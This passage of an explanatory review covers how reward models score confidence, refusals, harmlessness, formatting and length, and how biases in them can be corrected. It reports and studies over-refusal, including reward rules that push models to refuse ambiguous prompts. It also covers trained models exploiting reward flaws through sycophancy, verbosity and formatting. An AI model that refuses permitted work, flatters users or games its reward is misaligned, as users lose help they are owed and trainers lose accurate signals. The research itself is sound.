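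The design makes it hard to tell how many of the crowdworkers' mistakes happened because they couldn't check the claims. The researchers based difficulty on the probability Claude 2 gave each statement of being true, so the harder statements may be closer to the truth. One of the hardest, that evidence strongly suggests moderate wine drinking is good for your health, is more debatable than the easiest ones, such as that vaccines are dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions they used may be true. They also had no comparison group with internet access, so the experiment can't show whether checking would have helped.

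Cautious or uncertain responses tended to lose in two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, even on prompts without an objectively right answer. Inability to check answers therefore can't fully explain the preference for confidence either. People asking for advice may dislike hedging because it leaves them with less to act on.

Expert raters, or raters with more time, could still make better choices when there are facts to check. PPE assumes something similar, that experts would always prefer a correct answer, so it uses correctness labels in place of human preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* does not test that assumption. De Langis and colleagues' finding that more thorough readers agreed no more often does not test it either, because raters can agree on a wrong answer, and reading a claim is different from looking it up.

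Researchers could directly test whether raters choose confident wrong answers because they cannot check them. They would give the same pairs of responses to several randomly chosen groups of raters, some with search tools or extra time, and to specialists in the subject. If confident wrong answers won much less often among raters who could check, developers could improve their labels by paying for better rating conditions. If those answers won just as often, developers would have to score correctness separately from preference.

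## How are refusals and harmful answers scored?

Some developers score harmlessness separately, because a single score lets a response's usefulness offset its danger. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is on holiday. Working instructions might gain 3 points for usefulness and lose 2 for danger, for a total of 1, while a refusal scores 0. More detailed instructions might gain 4 and lose 2.5, for a total of 1.5. A model trained on this score would learn to give the more detailed instructions, even though they are more dangerous.

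A larger penalty for danger would fix this case. But someone locked out of their own house asks nearly the same question, and a reward model that can't distinguish the two requests would then mark down a useful answer. So correcting a reward model that scores harmful answers too highly can make it score unnecessary refusals too highly, and vice versa.

### Keeping helpfulness and harmlessness apart

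Developers can separate helpfulness from harmlessness when they collect data. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared responses for each in separate tasks, and Nvidia's raters skipped harmful requests altogether. But the separation is easy to lose. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, labels several attributes, but Movva and colleagues analysed a version that merges them into one comparison.

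A developer can instead train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. The developer can then set a minimum safety score and choose the most useful response that meets it. If the minimum in the example above were −1, both sets of instructions would fail, however useful they were.

Developers can also set explicit rules for the trade-off. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, describes two sets of rules that base the reward on the prompt's risk label and whether the model refuses. The second set also gives points for covering the content of a reference answer, but the table omits these points.

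| Risk label | First rules, refusing | First rules, answering | Second rules, refusing | Second rules, answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

"Ambiguous" here appears to mean that the risk is unclear, rather than the user's meaning. The first set of rules gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous prompt than for answering it, so a model that maximises the reward will always refuse such prompts. The second set removes that incentive.

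The first rules also encourage refusal when the model is unsure which label a prompt has. If the prompt is risky with probability p and otherwise benign, the average rewards are:

refusing: 3p − 1.5(1 − p)

answering: −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

Refusing scores higher than answering once p, the probability that a prompt is risky, exceeds one third. The model therefore does better by refusing a prompt with a 40% chance of being risky, even though the prompt is more likely to be benign. A developer might want this if a dangerous answer does more damage than a needless refusal. Explicit rules have the advantage that anyone can calculate the threshold, whereas nobody chooses the threshold of a reward model trained on preference pairs.

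### Which responses win depends on who is judging

Movva and colleagues' software found recurring differences between responses, or features, several of which concern refusals. The last column shows roughly how often the response with more of each feature wins, calculated from the change in win rate.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 43% |
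| PKU-SafeRLHF | Complies with a harmful request | −34 | 33% |
| Tülu 3 | Complies with requests that break content guidelines | +10 | 55% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 35% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 43% |

Responses that comply with harmful requests lose in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but on LMArena refusals lose, and refusing has the largest effect of any feature. A reward model trained on LMArena will therefore learn roughly the opposite preference about harmful requests from one trained on either of the other two datasets.

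The most likely reason is that the judges have different roles. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to consider harm, whereas LMArena's voters judge responses to their own requests. A voter who asked for an erotic story wants the story and has no reason to vote for a refusal. The Tülu 3 result is harder to explain this way, because the data was labelled by language models, which hadn't made the requests.

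The −31 covers refusals of every kind, so by itself it doesn't show that voters favour harmful answers. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the feature was strongest and concluded that the refusals were mostly right and the winning responses often unsafe. In one of the four examples they print, the user asks for sexual content about an animal. But in another, the user asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers, which is the kind of dark comedy that publishers print. Some of the votes against refusals may therefore be reasonable complaints about overcautious models.

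Voters marked down responses that avoided sexual content just as much after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data). Annoyance at refusals therefore can't fully explain why responses with sexual content win. Whether this preference is unsafe depends partly on the developer's policy, since some developers allow fictional sexual content between adults.

### Flipping 1,000 labels

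Movva and colleagues then tested whether a few labels were responsible for the unsafe preferences. They used the LMArena votes to train a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on RewardBench 2. It was correct 8.9% of the time on the safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned to prefer the wrong responses.

Next, they took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels, so that the refusal became the chosen response. After they swapped 1,000 pairs and retrained the model, its accuracy on safety was 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, such as mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

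This is a large improvement for a small change, as the two LMArena releases contained roughly 240,000 votes before filtering. But 46.2% is still poor compared with the 94.0% that Skywork's Qwen3-based 8B reward model scores on the same questions. The experiment also didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so it doesn't show how much safer such a model would be.

More importantly, the researchers didn't test whether the relabelled model had started to favour unnecessary refusals. The method selects pairs by how strongly one response refuses, and the refusal in the plane-crash interview pair was among the strongest. Swapping that label trains the reward model to favour refusing dark comedy. A developer could reduce this risk by having people read the 1,000 pairs before swapping the labels, although people disagree about what is harmful and sometimes contradict themselves.

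The same change greatly affects model rankings. LMArena ranks models by Elo, a rating calculated from their wins and losses. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A 112-point gain raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%.

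Newer, highly ranked models tended to lose the most points, which suggests that part of their lead came from refusing less often. The size of the changes partly reflects the method, because swapping a label turns a model's loss into a win. Leaving those votes out would be a milder correction and easier to defend, since no voter chose the refusal.

### How much reward harmlessness adds

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on HH-RLHF changes a reward model's scores. It compared two OpenAssistant reward models, each with 435 million parameters and built on DeBERTa. One was trained on three datasets covering tasks such as summarisation and web search, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF.

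GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in all 160,800 pairs on 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted this formula to each reward model's scores:

r(response) = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + ... + β₁₉f₁₉ + error

Here f is 1 if the response has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a separate constant for each prompt. Each β is the number of points that a feature adds when the others stay the same. (The researchers drop features that overlap too much with the rest.)

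Harmlessness added 2.09 points to a response's score in the model trained on HH-RLHF, after subtracting 0.85 in the earlier model. That is a substantial amount, since the later model's scores run from −8.5 to 6.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a 2.09-point lead has an 89% chance of being preferred. The extra training also reduced the effect of eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training on the labels therefore taught the reward model to favour harmlessness, and not just fluent writing.

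Even so, in 26% of all pairs the trained model gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. In 18% of pairs it disagreed with people both before and after the extra training, and in the other 8% it agreed before but disagreed afterwards. One might expect a better result, since the model was trained on these pairs.

Reward model errors probably don't explain most of this disagreement. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on average, so a model that matches the crowdworkers' labels 74% of the time is doing fairly well. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. Among the pairs it rated differently and on which the reward model had consistently disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings matched that label only 34% of the time. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that some of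 the human labels are confusing or wrong.

That comparison depends on how GPT-4 Turbo's preference is decided when one response is more helpful and the other is less harmful, which the paper leaves unclear. A footnote gives priority to helpfulness but then describes a case in which the less harmful response wins.

In a final experiment, the researchers had a small language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. They analysed only responses whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and the only feature with a statistically significant effect was positive tone. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong response were 1.13 times as high if the chosen response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high if the rejected response became more positive.

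The reward model therefore scores cheerful responses somewhat higher regardless of content. The effect is small, since multiplying the odds by 1.13 raises the share of pairs that switch from, say, 10% to about 11%. It might still matter for refusals, because a curt refusal could score slightly lower than a warm one that withholds the same information.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Harmlessness training may also affect the scores of harmless words. Christian and colleagues looked for such effects by having ten reward models score one-word answers naming the greatest thing ever.

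One developer built a small reward model on Google's Gemma 2 and another reward model on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs, profanities and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. The researchers suggest that the Gemma-based model shows stronger traces of harmlessness training and the Llama-based model stronger traces of helpfulness training. Both models also gave extremely low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

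To find out whether people would rank things as the reward models did, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
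|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The low scores don't necessarily mean that the reward models treat these groups as bad. One Gemma-based model seems to mark down any mention of Jews. The researchers also searched for short strings of tokens that this model scored especially low, and "Jews" appeared in such strings both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. If the model had learned that the group was bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the question about the worst thing.

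Christian and colleagues think this happens because words for minority groups often appear in hateful responses, which raters reject. Similarly, hate-speech detectors sometimes flag harmless sentences containing "Muslim" or "mosque". A language model trained on such scores might avoid mentioning these groups, even when a user asks about them.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by comparing reward models trained with and without harmlessness data. EloEverything's visitors also aren't a representative sample, and they answered a different question. One-word answers give no context, so the experiment can't show how a reward model would score a paragraph about Black history.

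The reward models also agreed with people less about bad things than about good ones. The rank correlation was 0.19 for the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. People ranked the Holocaust last, while most reward models ranked it considerably higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters for the better response, and never for the worse one, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. If so, the models may struggle to tell a mildly harmful answer from a very harmful one.

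Some of these values come from the pretrained model rather than from preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The pretrained models already showed this difference, and it persisted when the researchers trained reward models from both using identical data. They studied different words from those in the table, so their result doesn't explain the low scores for minority groups, but it shows that harmlessness training is not the only possible cause.

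### Do reward models penalise unnecessary refusals?

Some of the findings above suggest that reward models can favour a refusal even when no harm is at stake. The model that Revel and colleagues studied gave more credit for refusing after training on HH-RLHF, with harmlessness and helpfulness held equal. Christian and colleagues found that "impossible" and "depends" scored well as answers to questions about both the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. These questions are harmless, and neither word answers them. But the HH-RLHF model is small and old, and a reward model might score a full-length refusal differently from a one-word reply.

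People usually dislike refusals and other unhelpful replies. In PRISM, raters strongly preferred an informative answer of several sentences to a refusal or brief acknowledgement, with a win-rate change of +44. In HH-RLHF, however, responses that offered apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of addressing the prompt had a change of only −3, so a reward model trained on that data would penalise them very little.

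*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, but it doesn't measure how they score ordinary refusals. It discards a safety prompt if any response to it contains a standard refusal phrase such as "I cannot help with that".

Some developers add a separate reward for answering harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores on such requests: one from Skywork's second-generation Llama 3.1 8B reward model, to encourage helpful answers, and one from GPT-5 mini, an LLM judge, to discourage refusals. The judge's scale runs from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a response that lectures the user or refuses even safe, related requests. Adding the judge suggests that the developers didn't expect the Skywork model to penalise refusals enough by itself, but it doesn't show how that model scores them.

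One drawback of the scale is that it counts hedging as a partial refusal. Reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, including correct ones, and this judge would add to that penalty.

*SAVeR²* (2026) describes training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model must first reason about safety, conclude that the prompt is harmless, and then answer it. One reward checks that the answer is consistent with the reasoning, and another checks that it is correct and helpful. Without the second check, a model could earn the reward with a vague answer that technically wasn't a refusal.

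The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test with 166 prompts, written by the developers, in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Refusing lowers a model's score in every category except three: harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The open model Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 11.3 for GPT-5. The developers chose the categories because other models refuse them, not because the requests are harmless, so a higher score can mean fewer unnecessary refusals, more harmful answers, or both.

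## What do these scores do to a trained model, and can they be corrected?

A reward model that only slightly prefers lists can produce a language model that uses them almost every time. This happens because training favours whatever scores highest, even when raters' preference for it is weak.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer with headings to the same answer without them. A well-fitted reward model will score the version with headings 0.41 points higher. A language model could match the raters by using headings 60% of the time, but the standard training objective leads to a different result. Its ideal solution, which is also the basis of DPO, multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β). If the starting model uses headings half the time, the odds in favour of headings after training are e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β), to 1.

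| Weight on the penalty, β | Odds in favour of headings | Share of answers with headings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | about 3,300 to 1 | 99.97% |

Only a β of 1 reproduces the raters' split, and developers usually choose much smaller values, such as Malik and colleagues' 0.05. Real training runs stop before reaching the ideal solution, so the habit may not become this strong.

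Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and each has a 10% chance of containing headings. If the reward model gives headings any bonus, however small, a response with headings will score highest whenever at least one of the 16 has them. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. With 64 responses, it is 99.9%. When responses also differ in quality, a small bonus changes which one is chosen only if the best responses have similar scores.

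Formatting is also easier to change than quality. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues showed GPT-4 two correct answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow, and it preferred the more rigorous one. When they added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. A language model in training can likewise gain reward by adding bold text, without getting better at trigonometry.

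### How few labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data a reward model needs to pick up a preference for formatting. They removed all the examples that contained bold text or lists from a preference dataset. Then they added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except for the formatting, and labelled the formatted one as better. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind for each type of formatting.

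| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers the version with bold text | Prefers the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs are unusually easy to learn from, because only the formatting can explain the label. In ordinary data, a formatted response usually differs from the other response in other ways too, so the same number of pairs would probably have less effect.

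The researchers then used four of their reward models to train Llama 3 8B with DPO. For each of 59,000 prompts, the language model generated five responses, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair. All four trained models used more bold text and lists than the original, which already used a lot of both. This happened even when the reward model had been trained without any formatted examples.

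Training in several rounds increased the model's use of formatting. The researchers compared DPO on 60,000 prompts at once with three rounds of 20,000, in which the model wrote new responses before each round. After the first round, the model used about as much formatting as the one trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and it used more after later rounds. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores new responses throughout training, also increased formatting more than single-round DPO did. Scoring a model's current responses therefore makes it easier for the model to exploit the reward model's flaws.

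### What has happened to trained models

Longer answers are the best-documented effect of preference training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used three reward models to label DPO data for Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model. After training, its answers to test questions were 16% to 26% longer, and its use of bold text rose by 26% to 43%. The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy produced the largest increase in length. The trained models also won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, even after an adjustment for length, so the answers probably improved in other ways too, although GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge.

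Preference training can also affect how persuasive or flattering a model is. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF had made models more convincing to human evaluators without making their answers more correct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. A commercial update can combine many changes, so smaller controlled experiments give clearer evidence about the effect of a reward model.

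In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a reward model built on Mistral 7B to train two small open models with GRPO. Qwen3-4B's answers became 21% longer and Llama 3.2 3B's 6% longer, and an LLM judge found both models slightly more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of Skywork's second-generation reward models. That reward model tends to score hedged answers lower, but ordinary training with it barely changed the language model's stated confidence or factual accuracy. A bias in a reward model therefore doesn't always show up in the trained model.

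These models have only three or four billion parameters, so the results don't show whether leading commercial models have the same habits. HUMAINE's participants still complained about "walls of text" from models released in 2025 and 2026, but we can't tell from their complaints whether preference training was the cause.

### Correcting the training data

The simplest correction is to delete the examples that teach the wrong preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with a response that contained bold text or a list, which was 57% of the data. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either, but its accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

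Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples instead, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. To reduce a preference for jargon, for instance, they followed these steps:

1. Find pairs in the training data in which neither response contains jargon.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response with jargon.
3. Pair the rewrite with the original chosen response, and label the chosen response as better.
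4. Mix these new pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, so that the reward model doesn't drift too far from normal data.
5. Train the existing reward model further on the mixture.

The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied greatly between attributes.

| Attribute | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
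| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

The method made the reward models agree less with people about structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't favoured either attribute more than people did. The new examples still taught them to prefer responses without these attributes. A developer could avoid this by first checking which attributes the reward model favours more than people do, and correcting only those.

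The new pairs are also an indirect way to train a reward model not to favour jargon. The response with added jargon had already lost to the chosen one before GPT-4o rewrote it, so a reward model can often label the pair correctly from the original faults alone. Pairing the same response with and without jargon would isolate the effect of jargon, but someone would have to check that readers prefer the plain version. GPT-4o also wrote the test responses, so the improvement might be smaller on ordinary text. The reward models' average RewardBench scores hardly changed.

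Zhang and colleagues had more success with formatting by training a reward model to produce two scores. Training teaches the sum of the scores to predict the label, while pushing the first score to be unrelated to the amount of formatting and the second to follow it closely. The developer then discards the second score, which has absorbed the preference for formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, where 50% is neutral. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved. The method requires a way to measure the attribute automatically, which is easy for bold text but much harder for vagueness.

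### Removing a direction from the activations

A reward model can also be changed without further training. It first represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called activations, then typically computes the score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of this representation that tracks an unwanted attribute and removed that part.

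For length, they used the normal and verbose correct solutions from their length experiment. They averaged the activations for the verbose solutions, did the same for the normal ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, along which the activations tend to move as a solution gets longer. For every new response with activations h, they then calculated

h_new = h − α × (p·h) × p

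Here p·h measures how far the activations lie along the length direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

For example, suppose a reward model has only two activations. The first tracks length, the second tracks quality, and the score is the second plus half the first.

| Response | Length activation | Quality activation | Original score | Score without the length direction |
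|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, better | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Long, worse | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The long response scores higher at first, but lower once the influence of length is removed. The same operation works on a reward model that penalises length, because it removes that influence whether it is positive or negative.

The method reduced length-related biases in real reward models. For the old DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The newer models became less likely to penalise correct but verbose solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

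The correction also worked for hedging. Afterwards, all five reward models tended to prefer confident wording on questions they could answer correctly and hedged wording on questions they couldn't.

Removing too much of the direction can destroy useful information, as the test with confidence labels shows. Full removal raised the correlation between Skywork Qwen3 8B's preferred confidence label and its success from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 3.1 8B. Removing half left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged. With α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for all five reward models. The direction evidently contains both an unwarranted preference for confidence and some information about correctness, so developers would have to tune α for each model.

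The method failed for sycophancy because reducing harmful agreement also reduced useful agreement or caused other problems. This makes sense if the activations that represent agreement and correctness overlap. When a user suggests the right answer, a response that agrees is also correct.

Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction with best-of-n, using 64 responses per prompt. On general requests, it improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models, as measured by a length-adjusted win rate. On school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gains are small, partly because scores for responses to the same prompt already correlated only weakly with length. For the general requests, they had to calculate a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so the direction may not transfer well between types of request.

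### Adjusting scores when the reward model is used

Developers can also adjust the scores without changing the reward model. A length penalty, for instance, subtracts 0.001 points per character. A more flexible method, from Huang and colleagues, estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it, so that long and short responses have similar scores on average.

Shinoda and colleagues compared both with their own method, which edits individual neurons to correct for five cues at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and how many words the response shares with the prompt. They ran the reward model on 500 examples and recorded how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with each cue. When scoring new responses, they fixed the neurons with the strongest positive or negative correlations at their median activations, so those neurons contributed the same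 amount to every score, however long or heavily formatted the response was.

They tested the methods on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates pairs where the better response is more elaborately presented from pairs where it is plainer. The results below are for FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3.

| Correction | Accuracy when the better response is more elaborate | Accuracy when the better response is plainer | Overall accuracy |
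|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron replacement | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The score adjustments improved accuracy on plain responses but reduced it on elaborate ones. Huang and colleagues' method roughly replaced poor accuracy on plain responses with poor accuracy on elaborate ones. Neuron replacement, which edited fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, avoided this trade-off. Shinoda and colleagues present this as the method's main advantage, but for FsfairX the method avoided the trade-off by changing almost nothing. When FsfairX labelled training data, it chose the longer response 63% of the time, both with and without the correction.

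The method did slightly better on a smaller reward model called GRM, where it edited 1.7% of the neurons and accuracy on plain responses rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. In three of four settings, language models trained on the corrected labels had win rates 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than models trained on the original labels. Gains this small could be due to chance.

The length penalty had a much larger effect on trained models. When GRM labelled the data with a length penalty, Gemma's answers became 10% shorter than before any preference training. They also contained about a third more exclamation marks than after training with GRM's ordinary scores. The length penalty seems to have caused this increase, although there was still less than one exclamation mark per answer, and there was no such increase with FsfairX.

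### When a correction moves the problem

Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution. Training still favours higher-scoring responses even when length earns less reward. If other attributes still raise the score, the model's responses may show more of those instead.

Their main experiment used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, with this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

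The training was run four times at each of three λ values, 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, every token lowers the score by 0.08 points, so a seven-word hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowers it by at least half a point. This penalty adds to the reward model's existing bias against hedging.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
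| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change reliably. The penalty must have caused the other changes, because training without it left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

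The experiment shows that a length penalty can do damage elsewhere. It is less clear that the pressure moved from length to confidence, as the researchers suggest. Stated confidence rose by only four points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from more wrong answers. Accuracy may have fallen for another reason, such as shorter answers leaving less room to work towards the right one. The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens is worth 2.7 points, the same as the reward model's margin for a response it predicts people would prefer 94% of the time. A weaker penalty might have done less harm.

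Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which the writer asked whether they had behaved badly and other users decided that they had. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't. Telling people they were wrong apparently takes more explanation, so a length penalty could favour telling them they were right. That didn't happen in the training experiment, but the link gives developers a reason to check whether a length penalty increases sycophancy.

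### Why ordinary tests miss this

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the trained model's quality and to its other unwanted attributes.

| Quality of the trained model | Other unwanted attributes unchanged | Another unwanted attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Bias substitution |
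| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, as RewardBench does. The researchers prove that such a test can't reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Their proof describes four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses, so every possible test result is the same in all four. But training begins from a different language model in each case, and each trained model ends up in a different cell of the table.

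This is because the test covers existing responses, whereas training produces new ones that depend on the starting model. The proof shows that fixed tests can't guarantee success, but they can still be useful, since benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well.

Huang and colleagues' length adjustment has this problem. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to a set of general requests. But among responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n compares, the four newer reward models penalised length after the adjustment, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics, all five favoured length after the adjustment. One reward model's best-of-n accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

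The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. One of these was the direction-removal method, which Lamparth helped to develop and which still improved results for four of the five reward models. Another 12 found that quality rose after training or best-of-n sampling, but didn't track enough other attributes to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 never measured quality after either step.

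They advise using the corrected reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. Developers should then report correctness together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They could also report how often the model asks a clarifying question. Such questions are usually short and don't commit to an answer, so a length penalty might encourage them and a preference for confidence might discourage them.

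### Choosing the correction for each dataset

Liu and colleagues designed BiasReducer to correct several attributes and to choose which ones to correct for each new dataset. It changes only the weights that turn the activations into a score.

The method first learns to recognise a list of attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use, in the reward model's activations. It learns them from natural differences between responses and from rewrites that increase or decrease one attribute. For each attribute, it then finds the direction C in which the activations tend to move as the attribute increases, and changes the weights w as follows:

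w_new = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

If the direction and strength are the same, this is mathematically equivalent to removing C from the activations, as Fein and colleagues did. One difference is that BiasReducer sets the strength λ to the value that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

It also differs in selecting corrections automatically. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how closely the original scores follow them and by how much each correction would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies the corrections with the best totals, up to four in the main version. It requires no data on which responses people preferred, and with 100 examples it made the same selection as with the full dataset 89% of the time.

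Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks of paired responses, where random guessing scores 50%. They also compared BiasReducer to further training on counterexamples, which is similar to the approach Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Original reward models | Trained on counterexamples | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
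| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

The 18-point gain on the Arena votes is the largest, but it only raises the reward models' average accuracy to the level of guessing. The original models did worse than chance because style led them to the wrong response, and BiasReducer seems to have removed much of that influence.

Choosing a correction for each dataset worked better than using a fixed one on two of the three benchmarks. The version of BiasReducer that applies a single correction gained 15.7 points on the Arena votes, compared with 10.1 for the best fixed correction, and 6.0 points on JudgeBiasBench, compared with 1.0. On RM-Bench, the fixed correction did slightly better.

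Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with the corrected scores, following part of the advice above. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

| Language model | Reward model used in training | Quality (1 to 10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
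| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The correction prevented most of the increase in length and reduced sycophancy to below its original level, while quality improved or stayed the same. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score because they show what the trained models do. However, they come from only the Mistral-based reward model, which was a favourable case because it was the most biased of the five on the Arena votes and improved the most when corrected.

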